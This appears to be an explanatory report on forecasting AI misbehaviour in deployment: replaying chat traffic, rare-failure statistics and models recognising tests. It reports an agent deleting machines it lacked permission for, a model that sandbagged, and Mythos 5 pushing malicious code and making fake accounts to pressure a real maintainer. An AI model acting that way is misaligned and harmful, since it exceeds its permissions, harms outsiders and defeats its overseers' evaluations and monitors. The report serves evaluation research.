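| April 20, with corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

One mistake was a copying error: the registered file listed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the simulation's estimate of 127 look more accurate than it was. Correcting that number accounts for the entire change in the average comparison with GPT-5.2's rates. The other mistake had made the line from the hard prompts look worse than it was. The researchers don't treat the final p-value of 0.047 as confirmation that the simulation beats the line, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

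The researchers published all three stages, even though both corrections made their method look worse. The forecasts in the main results were made without knowledge of the outcome, but OpenAI had different ones when it decided to release GPT-5.4. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), which OpenAI published with the model, estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with the company's harassment policy, which leaves 46.6 violations per 100,000. OpenAI expected the real figure to be lower because other safeguards would stop some violations. The revised forecast was 36.5, and the measured rate was 63.4. The more realistic replay therefore gave the worse forecast for harassment, though changes in grading could explain some of the difference.

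### A 21-fold miss

The simulation's largest error was on *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, possibly because training had rewarded the appearance of searching. It is the only significant new kind of misalignment that the researchers know of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. Their automated audit found it when they retrospectively simulated GPT-5.1's release. That result is encouraging but limited, because it covers one fairly common behaviour that they already knew existed. In GPT-5.4's real conversations, the audit found nothing new above the rate it could reliably detect.

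For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. GPT-5.2's real rate had been 11.0, so the simulation predicted a decrease when the rate increased. Sampling error can't explain a gap this large, because a rate of 35 would produce about 70 cases in a replay of 200,000 conversations, and the forecast corresponds to about three.

To find where errors like this come from, the researchers ran a further simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 replayed its own traffic. That splits the error into two parts:

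forecast / real rate = (replay of old traffic / replay of new traffic) × (replay of new traffic / real rate)

The first ratio reflects only the change in what users ask, and the second reflects only differences between the replay and the live product, such as tools that work differently. These effects can cancel out. If newer conversations produce half as much misbehaviour as older ones, but the replay misses half of the misbehaviour, the forecast will match the production rate by coincidence.

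The largest errors came mostly from the replay. With a perfect replay, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the replay errors arose mainly because the replies were generated through different software from the live product's. They have since fixed this, and if they are right about the cause, later forecasts should be better. However, the 2.5 estimate comes from a single change of model, and a release that gives users very different tools could change their requests much more.

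Traffic also changes while the model stays the same. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. OpenAI changes the model's standing instructions during a deployment, which may explain some of the weekly variation. The researchers had sampled old conversations from a long period and now think using only the most recent ones would have worked better.

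A developer can estimate the replay error before release by having the old model replay its own traffic. In the hate category, GPT-5.2's rate was 14.3 per 100,000 in simulation and 17.8 in production, so the replay was too low by a factor of 1.24. Multiplying the forecast for GPT-5.4 by 1.24 raises it from 25.1 to 31.2, closer to the actual 39.0. Applying the same correction to all nine categories in the earlier table reduces the median error from about 1.5 to 1.25, slightly better than reusing the old rates. However, it makes the forecasts for sexual content and non-violent wrongdoing worse. Because this check covers only nine categories and was done after the fact, it is only a reason to try the correction on the next release.

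This correction is also a translation factor, from replay to production. Unlike the line from hard prompts, it doesn't depend on how hard the test prompts were, because both sides of the ratio come from the same model and the same kind of conversation. It doesn't work for a behaviour that the old model never showed.

### Using public conversations

Only OpenAI can replay ChatGPT's private traffic. Outsiders could use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, whose users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting their conversations be published. Williams and colleagues had three newer models write the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the results with each model's real rates. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private traffic. Using WildChat, they also correctly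 predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with real rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11. With a forecast of 10 per 100,000, the real rate could therefore be from about 1 to 110 per 100,000. Forecasts this imprecise can distinguish common problems from rare ones, but they can't establish whether a model stays under a limit of 20 per 100,000.

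WildChat is weakest where AI use has changed most since 2024. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors for the six behaviours they associate most with agents, such as lying about tools, were about 37 times as large as for the rest. A few very large errors may account for most of that difference, since their average error for misaligned behaviours as a whole is only 3.6. WildChat did reproduce GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at roughly the real rate, so old conversations can still reveal a new model's quirks.

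Outside researchers also can't usually read a model's full chain of thought. Hiding it from the grader raised that average error only slightly, from 3.6 to 4.0, but about tripled the error on concealed uncertainty, probably because a grader that sees only a confident answer can't easily tell that the model was unsure.

Public conversations can be used to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long, high-stakes scenarios. The two methods put 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order.

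Ordinary chats and invented emergencies rank models surprisingly similarly. Sheahan and Carroll think WildChat may pick up a general tendency that also shows in high-stakes situations. They also suggest another explanation, that Petri's overall score mostly reflects common failings such as poor refusals and made-up facts. The data don't show which is right. The judge, an OpenAI model, might also favour other OpenAI models. Replacing it with an older OpenAI model hardly changed the order, but that doesn't rule out bias. The comparison also didn't include the other companies' real rates, so it shows only that the two tests agree. The 63.9% for OpenAI's own models is better evidence of how well WildChat ranks models in deployment.

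### Agents that act on the world

Replaying a chat requires only text, but a coding agent may edit files, run programs and contact other computers hundreds of times in one task. Those files and services have changed by the time of the replay. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the harm the researchers are trying to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model play the part of the tools. When the agent runs a command, this *tool simulator* writes the response that the real system might have given. They tested it on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator had several sources to draw on:

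- the original task record, so that an identical command could get an identical response
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run some commands for real
- a database of past commands and responses
- read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, the researchers asked a judge, also a language model, which of two endings to a task was real and which was simulated. The judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra sources and 49.5% with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A more capable judge might still detect a difference. The original record is also least useful when the new model does something its predecessor didn't, which is when the forecast matters most.

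Comparing the simulation's rates with known ones is a more direct check. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own Codex tasks, its rates of misaligned behaviour were, according to OpenAI, "just about" within the margin of error of the real ones. When GPT-5.5 replayed the same tasks, its rates were higher than GPT-5.4's in most categories.

### Later forecasts

OpenAI has kept using the method but has not been able to check every forecast. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the replay software had changed too much since the GPT-5.5 forecasts to compare them fairly with GPT-5.5's real rates. The company intends to make such checks possible in future. Checking a forecast requires keeping the measurements the same until the outcome is known, which conflicts with improving the software between releases.

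With GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, OpenAI began emphasising the predicted change from one model to the next. Both models replay the same conversations, so faults in the replay partly cancel out. OpenAI predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by about 40%, to 0.07% of replies, and that bad responses on mental health would fall by about 40%, to 0.02%. These were the only two changes in disallowed content that were statistically significant under OpenAI's test. That test would flag up to one in ten unchanged categories by chance, and OpenAI did not correct for testing many categories.

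Before release, OpenAI also measured the replay error by having GPT-5.5 replay its own traffic. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Much of the error for disallowed content could be sampling noise, but several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be sampling noise. These figures don't include error from changes in what users ask, so the full forecast error could be larger.

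One forecast for agents can be checked against real use. In simulated coding work inside OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without permission. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' real use of the model. In one case, Sol could not find three remote machines it had permission to delete, so it picked three others, shut down what was running on them and may have destroyed unsaved work. The agreement is good evidence that the simulation can predict when agents' behavior will get worse. However, some of the replayed tasks came from an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so this wasn't purely a forecast.

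Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI's monitor had judged misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought. If it did the same for Astra, some of the fall in flags could come from misbehaviour that the monitor no longer detects, and checking against real traffic with the same monitor would not reveal this.

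## Estimating rare failures from small samples

Replaying old conversations can measure a failure only if it happens often enough to appear in the replay. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models answer billions a day. If a model fails catastrophically once in every 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing such a failure, but a billion real conversations would contain about 100.

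### What a clean test rules out

A test without failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

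p ≈ 3/n

If a model completes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this *rule of three* to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the limit is 0.3%, or 30,000 failures in 10 million conversations. The true number may be much lower, but lowering the limit to 30 failures would take a million tests without a failure.

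Kaur applied this reasoning to eight safety test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. If a model has no failures on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, the upper limit on its true failure rate is 0.57%. The table shows how likely a model is to pass with no failures, depending on its true failure rate and the number of prompts.

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
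|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A run with no failures on AdvBench is good evidence against a 1% failure rate but almost no evidence against a rate of one in 10,000.

Real tests provide weaker evidence than these figures suggest, because their prompts aren't independent. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. By Kaur's formula, if prompts come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. That raises the upper limit from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Similarly, if an expert tries a hundred attacks, each based on the response to the last, they count as one trial.

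OpenAI faced a harder version of the problem when it searched GPT-5.4's real conversations for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, because one odd reply doesn't establish a new kind. Williams and colleagues therefore required at least ten cases in a sample of about 700,000 replies. They allowed for up to ten unknown kinds and accepted a 5% chance of missing at least one, or 0.5% for each. A kind expected to appear 20 times in the sample has about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times, so the lowest rate that met their standard was about 20 in 700,000, or 0.00286%.

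The search could therefore rule out only new behaviours that occur in more than roughly 0.003% of replies, or 30,000 per billion. The rule of three alone would give a limit about seven times lower. Even the higher limit assumes that the automated audit finds every behaviour that appears ten times.

### Forecasting the worst query

The rule of three uses only whether each response was a failure. Jones and colleagues get more information from each query by estimating its *elicitation probability*, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A model might refuse one query every time and comply with another once in 10,000 attempts. A test with one response per query would probably record refusals for both, although the second query is much more dangerous.

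To forecast the worst query in a large deployment, the researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They take the ten highest scores in the test and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. *Extreme value theory*, the statistics of maximums, implies that for many distributions these points fall near a straight line. The researchers fit a line and extend it to rarer queries to forecast the score that one query in n would reach in a deployment of n queries.

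A straight line on this scale means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies ln p by the same factor. In this invented example, the factor is 0.75 and the test has 1,000 queries:

| Rarity of query | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁸ | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10^(−4.5), or 1 in 32,000 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10^(−3.375), or 1 in 2,400 | Forecast |

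Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the actual worst case. The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the true one 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

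The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the forecasts must have been very far off. Most of them were for the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same dangerous information. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled up to 500 responses per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any that contained a key term, such as a necessary ingredient. Three times out of four, they correctly predicted whether the worst query's probability of producing such a response would exceed 50%.

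A deployment can be risky even if each query is unlikely to cause harm. If 100,000 queries each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude when they used 1,000 test queries.

The method did worse on real prompts from outside the original study. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) measured the probability that a model's response to WildChat prompts marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models tested.

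A forecast can be too low because the line describes only the kinds of prompt in the sample. In another of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and the strongest attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A sample of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the sample contains none, the line fitted to it describes only the weaker attacks. They built this experiment to make the forecast fail, so it shows how a forecast can fail but not how often this happens. They also fine-tuned models to make the models' highest scores easier to forecast, which cut the squared error by a factor of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. The fine-tuning requires a large, realistic set of queries, and the largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters.

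### Drawing risky inputs on purpose

*Importance sampling* makes failures common in the test and then corrects for having done so. The evaluator draws inputs from a riskier mix than ordinary use and averages the results with weights:

estimated failure rate = average of [p(x) / q(x)] × f(x)

Here p(x) is how often input x occurs in ordinary use, q(x) is how often the evaluator draws it, and f(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose one in 100,000 ordinary messages is risky, and the evaluator makes half the test messages risky. Each risky message then has a weight of (1/100,000) / (1/2), or 1/50,000. If 1,000 test messages produce 100 failures, all on risky messages, the estimate is 0.1 × 1/50,000, or two failures per million. An ordinary sample of 1,000 messages would almost certainly contain no failures. OpenAI's hard prompts also over-represent risky requests, but by an unknown amount,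 so their results can't be corrected this way.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating rare-output probabilities against known answers. They ran three tiny language models on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight artificial sources and counted how often each token was a model's top choice for the next token. They picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, then estimated these probabilities using only 65,536 runs of the model. Importance sampling gave better estimates than ordinary sampling or extrapolating from the model's internal values.

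Wu and Hilton's method has to find inputs that cause the failure, and it can give an estimate of zero when it finds none. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that this often happens for the rarest outputs. An evaluator could wrongly conclude from that zero that the failure doesn't happen. Wu and Hilton's test was also far simpler than ordinary chatbot use, because each "failure" was a single token and the words in the inputs were independent of each other.

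Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so the same request can produce a safe answer one time and a harmful one the next. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models, without using tricks to get round their safety training. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

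| Model | One answer per request | 10,000 answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request was impractical, so the researchers used importance sampling. They made an unsafe version of each model by adjusting its internal activity, collected answers from that version, and weighted each answer by its probability under the normal model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. With 500 answers, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

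The estimates depended heavily on how the user phrased the request. Another model reworded each request 25 times, and the rewordings were not designed to be more effective as attacks. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst rewording. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when people phrase the same request differently.

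The method requires access to the model's weights, and finding a good unsafe version depends on having some harmful answers to learn from. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, avoid the need for harmful answers by training the model's weights towards the failure. For outputs with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. These outputs were particular tokens, not harmful acts, and the models had at most 2.6 billion parameters. In the smaller model, 95% of estimates for such rare outputs were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

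### When real queries differ from test queries

All these methods assume that the evaluator knows the mix of queries in deployment or can sample from it. Jones and colleagues state this assumption but do not test what happens when it fails. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 give extremely long answers to artificially generated prompts. They warn that their figures are useful for comparing models but do not estimate how often such answers occur in deployment.

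A change in a very small group of users can make an estimated failure rate badly wrong. Suppose one message in 100,000 comes from people whose requests make a model fail 10% of the time, and the model never fails for anyone else. The failure rate is one per million messages, and importance sampling could measure it accurately. After release, a forum post attracts more of these people, and their share rises to one message in 1,000. The failure rate is now 100 per million, although 99.9% of the traffic is unchanged. A test on a million of the old messages would have had a 37% chance of finding no failures, in which case the rule of three would have given an upper limit of three per million.

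A shift this small could change an ordinary accuracy score by at most about 0.1 percentage points, so a developer watching average performance wouldn't notice it. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, if the deployment is large enough, two sets of risk scores can be almost identical by standard distance measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases. When they drew the sample only from the mildest attacks on the password and the deployment from the others, the forecast's squared error more than quadrupled.

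Reweighting can correct the estimate if the evaluator learns the group's new share, but that share is usually unknown before release. Jones and colleagues suggest building tests from past usage or a small public trial, then updating the forecast from live traffic.

These methods can't estimate the rate of a failure that requires a tool or permission the model didn't have in the test. A chatbot without access to files can't delete one, so the probability of that failure is zero for every query. There are no failures for importance sampling to weight and no rising scores to extrapolate from. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations to measure rarer failures, but they acknowledge that this won't be enough if old conversations don't lead the model to use its new abilities. The evaluator has to add the tool to the test, in a simulated environment if necessary, and collect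 the kinds of requests people would send to a model that has it.

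## Models that can tell a test from real use

Even a test with the right tools and a realistic mix of requests can mislead an evaluator if the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently. Language models have become better at recognising tests as their general abilities have improved, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect emissions tests.

Recognition is a particular threat to translation factors because it can change from one model to the next while everything else stays the same. Suppose a model recognises a share a of the test cases. It misbehaves in a fraction u of the cases it recognises and a fraction v of the rest, so its score is

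test rate = au + (1 − a)v

Suppose two models misbehave in 10% of the cases they don't recognise as tests and in none of the cases they do. The older model recognises 20% of the test cases and so misbehaves in 8% of them, while the newer one recognises 80% and misbehaves in 2%. If neither ever mistakes real use for a test, both will misbehave 10% of the time when real users send the same requests. Multiplying the newer model's test rate by the older model's ratio of real-use rate to test rate (10 / 8 = 1.25) would give a prediction of 2.5%, a quarter of the true rate.

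Discarding the cases in which the model mentions being tested wouldn't reliably make the remaining results match its behaviour in deployment. The model may recognise a test without saying so, and the cases that are hard to recognise as tests may differ from the others in ways that also affect its behaviour.

### What GPT-5.2 can detect and what it mentions

A model may be able to recognise a test when asked, yet not think about whether it is being tested while it works. It may also think about this and behave the same way. Recognising a test makes the results a worse guide to deployment only if it changes the model's behaviour, but the ability to recognise tests is much easier to measure than that change.

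In 2025 Needham and colleagues tested whether models can tell evaluations from real use by showing them transcripts and asking which kind each was. Williams and colleagues did the same with GPT-5.2, using a separate copy of the model to classify the transcripts. They also used monitors to check the reasoning GPT-5.2 produced during each task. One monitor checked for statements that the task was a test of *alignment*, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend. Another checked for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how overseers will check the work.

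| Source of transcripts | Detector says "test" | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed ChatGPT conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
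| Private question-answering test | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| Private coding test | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

The detector's reasoning suggests that it relied mainly on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. It identified almost every transcript from the scheming tests as a test, but the reasoning of the model being tested mentioned an alignment test in only about a quarter of them. The true rate of recognition during the task could be anywhere between those figures, because only the detector was asked directly whether it was looking at a test.

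The 5.4% of real conversations that the detector labelled as tests are false positives. Many seem to come from users trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments, which resemble tests. Real conversations far outnumber tests, so even a low error rate produces many false positives. If a developer ran 10,000 tests and then had a million real conversations, the detector would label about 10,000 tests and 54,000 real conversations as tests, and 84% of those labels would be wrong. A model that took extra care whenever a conversation looked like a test would also take extra care with some real users.

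The detector labeled replayed and real conversations "test" at about the same rate, so its labels are almost useless for telling them apart. That is encouraging for forecasts based on replay. However, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, and a new model continuing its predecessor's might be better at recognizing a replay.

### Changing a model's awareness

Researchers can check whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by altering the model's awareness of being tested while keeping the task the same. Comparing tests the model recognises with tests it doesn't can't establish an effect, because the two groups may differ in other ways. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes two such experiments. Covert misbehaviour increased when researchers removed remarks about testing from a model's reasoning, and decreased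 when they inserted such remarks from other transcripts into reasoning that had none.

The changes were statistically clear but didn't account for all the behaviour. The speaker suggests that deleting the words may leave some recognition in place. If so, the experiment underestimates how much recognition matters.

Another approach works on a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes. Researchers compare activations during tests with those during real conversations and find a direction, c, in which they differ. They then add a multiple of it while the model runs:

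h′ = h + αc

Here h is the original activation and h′ is the altered one. A positive α is meant to strengthen the model's representation of being tested, and a negative α is meant to weaken it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applies this to six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. It compares real conversations with tests of honesty and truthfulness, so the direction might partly reflect the topic of honesty rather than the presence of a test.

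Anthropic uses similar methods on its own models. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* (Yalvaçer) reports that the company looks for unspoken awareness of being tested in the model's activations and studies what happens when it suppresses them. For the later Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript of an automated behaviour audit, and a judge model scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's internal activity links awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

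An evaluator can't correct the audit's results from that share alone. Suppose the audit found misbehaviour in 1% of all transcripts, none of it in the 43% where awareness shaped a choice. If those transcripts would otherwise have had the same rate of misbehaviour as the rest, the corrected rate is 1% / 0.57, or about 1.8%. If awareness prevented misbehaviour in every one of them, the corrected rate is 44%. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size of the effect, or even its direction.

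A model can recognise a test and still misbehave, so it isn't obvious which way this recognition shifts test results. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, an overview on the forum LessWrong, describes tests of Meta's Muse Spark by Apollo Research, a company that looks for deception in AI models. Muse Spark mentioned testing more often than any model Apollo had tested before, and named Apollo in its reasoning, but it still took covert actions and deliberately underperformed.

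### The July 2026 incident

A model that thinks it is being tested may also do things it would not do if it thought the people involved were real. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, considered this explanation after one of its evaluations went wrong in July 2026.

AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left real internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its generally available models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, created fake accounts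 to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August AISI's researchers were still unsure when the model had understood that its actions were real. If it attacked only because it thought the maintainer was fictional, the incident would be weaker evidence about how it treats people it knows are real.

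Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested that explanation in a study for AISI, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). On a long task, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and inserted as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue, using another AI model to simulate the tools so that nothing could reach the outside world. Separately, they asked Mythos 5 whether the attack was within the scope of the exercise and whether it would harm a real person.

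With about four additions, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But its attack rate didn't fall, and with all 16 additions it attacked in every run. The researchers then added a section that told it in capital letters not to attack, but it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%). With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

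These results are strong evidence that the attack was not mainly caused by mistaking the maintainer for a fictional person. If it had been, evidence that the maintainer was real should have made the attack less common. Information about who would be harmed had no effect, while a direct prohibition had a large one.

Järviniemi and colleagues think that the model engaged in a form of "motivated reasoning", in which it looked for reasons to consider its plan acceptable. For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and concluded that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. The researchers listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used these arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability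 doesn't explain them.

But the replays were also simulations, and Mythos 5 may sometimes have detected this. Its answers to questions also don't directly measure what it took to be true while working. According to iTnews, AISI has said that the test conditions don't reflect how customers use Mythos 5, so neither the nine runs in 43 nor the replays give a rate for real use.

The replays show that a model's answers about an action can be a poor predictor of whether it will take that action. Mythos 5 would have passed a test based on its answers but failed the same test based on its behaviour. Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers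 and behaviour in just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Evaluators who misunderstand the test conditions can also mislead a model about its situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to real systems during tests by an outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet.

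### Why newer models scored better

To see how common such attacks are, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises. Each began with a summary of failed attempts, and the researchers recorded whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it held back |
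|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The attack rate in one of these two AISI tests is a poor guide even to the rate in the other. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack in the 100 exercises but often continued one in the replays of the July incident, which started with the attack already under way. Its reasoning in the exercises suggests that it would have attacked more often if attacking had been easier.

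The newer Anthropic models did far better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs, but when asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the improvement to training.

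A rough calculation suggests that test awareness is unlikely to explain the whole fall in the attack rate. If Mythos 5.1 were as inclined to attack as Mythos 5, and held back only when it recognised a test, it would have to recognise 99.5% of the exercises for its rate to fall from 60% to 0.3%. In Anthropic's audit, awareness shaped a choice in 35% of Mythos 5.1's transcripts. If awareness had prevented attacks at that rate, the attack rate would have fallen only to 39%. The comparison is imprecise because the audit used different scenarios, and models may recognise AISI's exercises more easily. Recognition could still account for much of the fall.

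Recognising a test can also lead a model to misbehave more than it would in real use. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results from its tools were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. Astra's 32% may therefore be higher than it would be with real targets. The attacks still broke the rules of the exercise. AISI's researchers advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model says that nothing is real, partly because some models also say this in real use.

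### A safe test of a dangerous system

More realistic tests would be harder to recognise, but some safety researchers argue that one difference will always remain. Evaluators who don't yet trust a model have to limit the damage it can do in a test, while a model in deployment needs some power to affect the world to be useful, and it could do harm with that power. A sufficiently capable model might be able to detect the difference. AISI's exercise was more realistic than most because it used the real internet, which is also why it reached people who had nothing to do with it.

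Measuring awareness has the same problem, because before release evaluators have no real use of the new model to compare with its tests. They can check whether the model distinguishes an obvious test from an imitation of deployment, but the imitation is also a test. Failure to tell the two apart is reassuring only if telling a test from real deployment is at least as hard, which is difficult to establish in advance.

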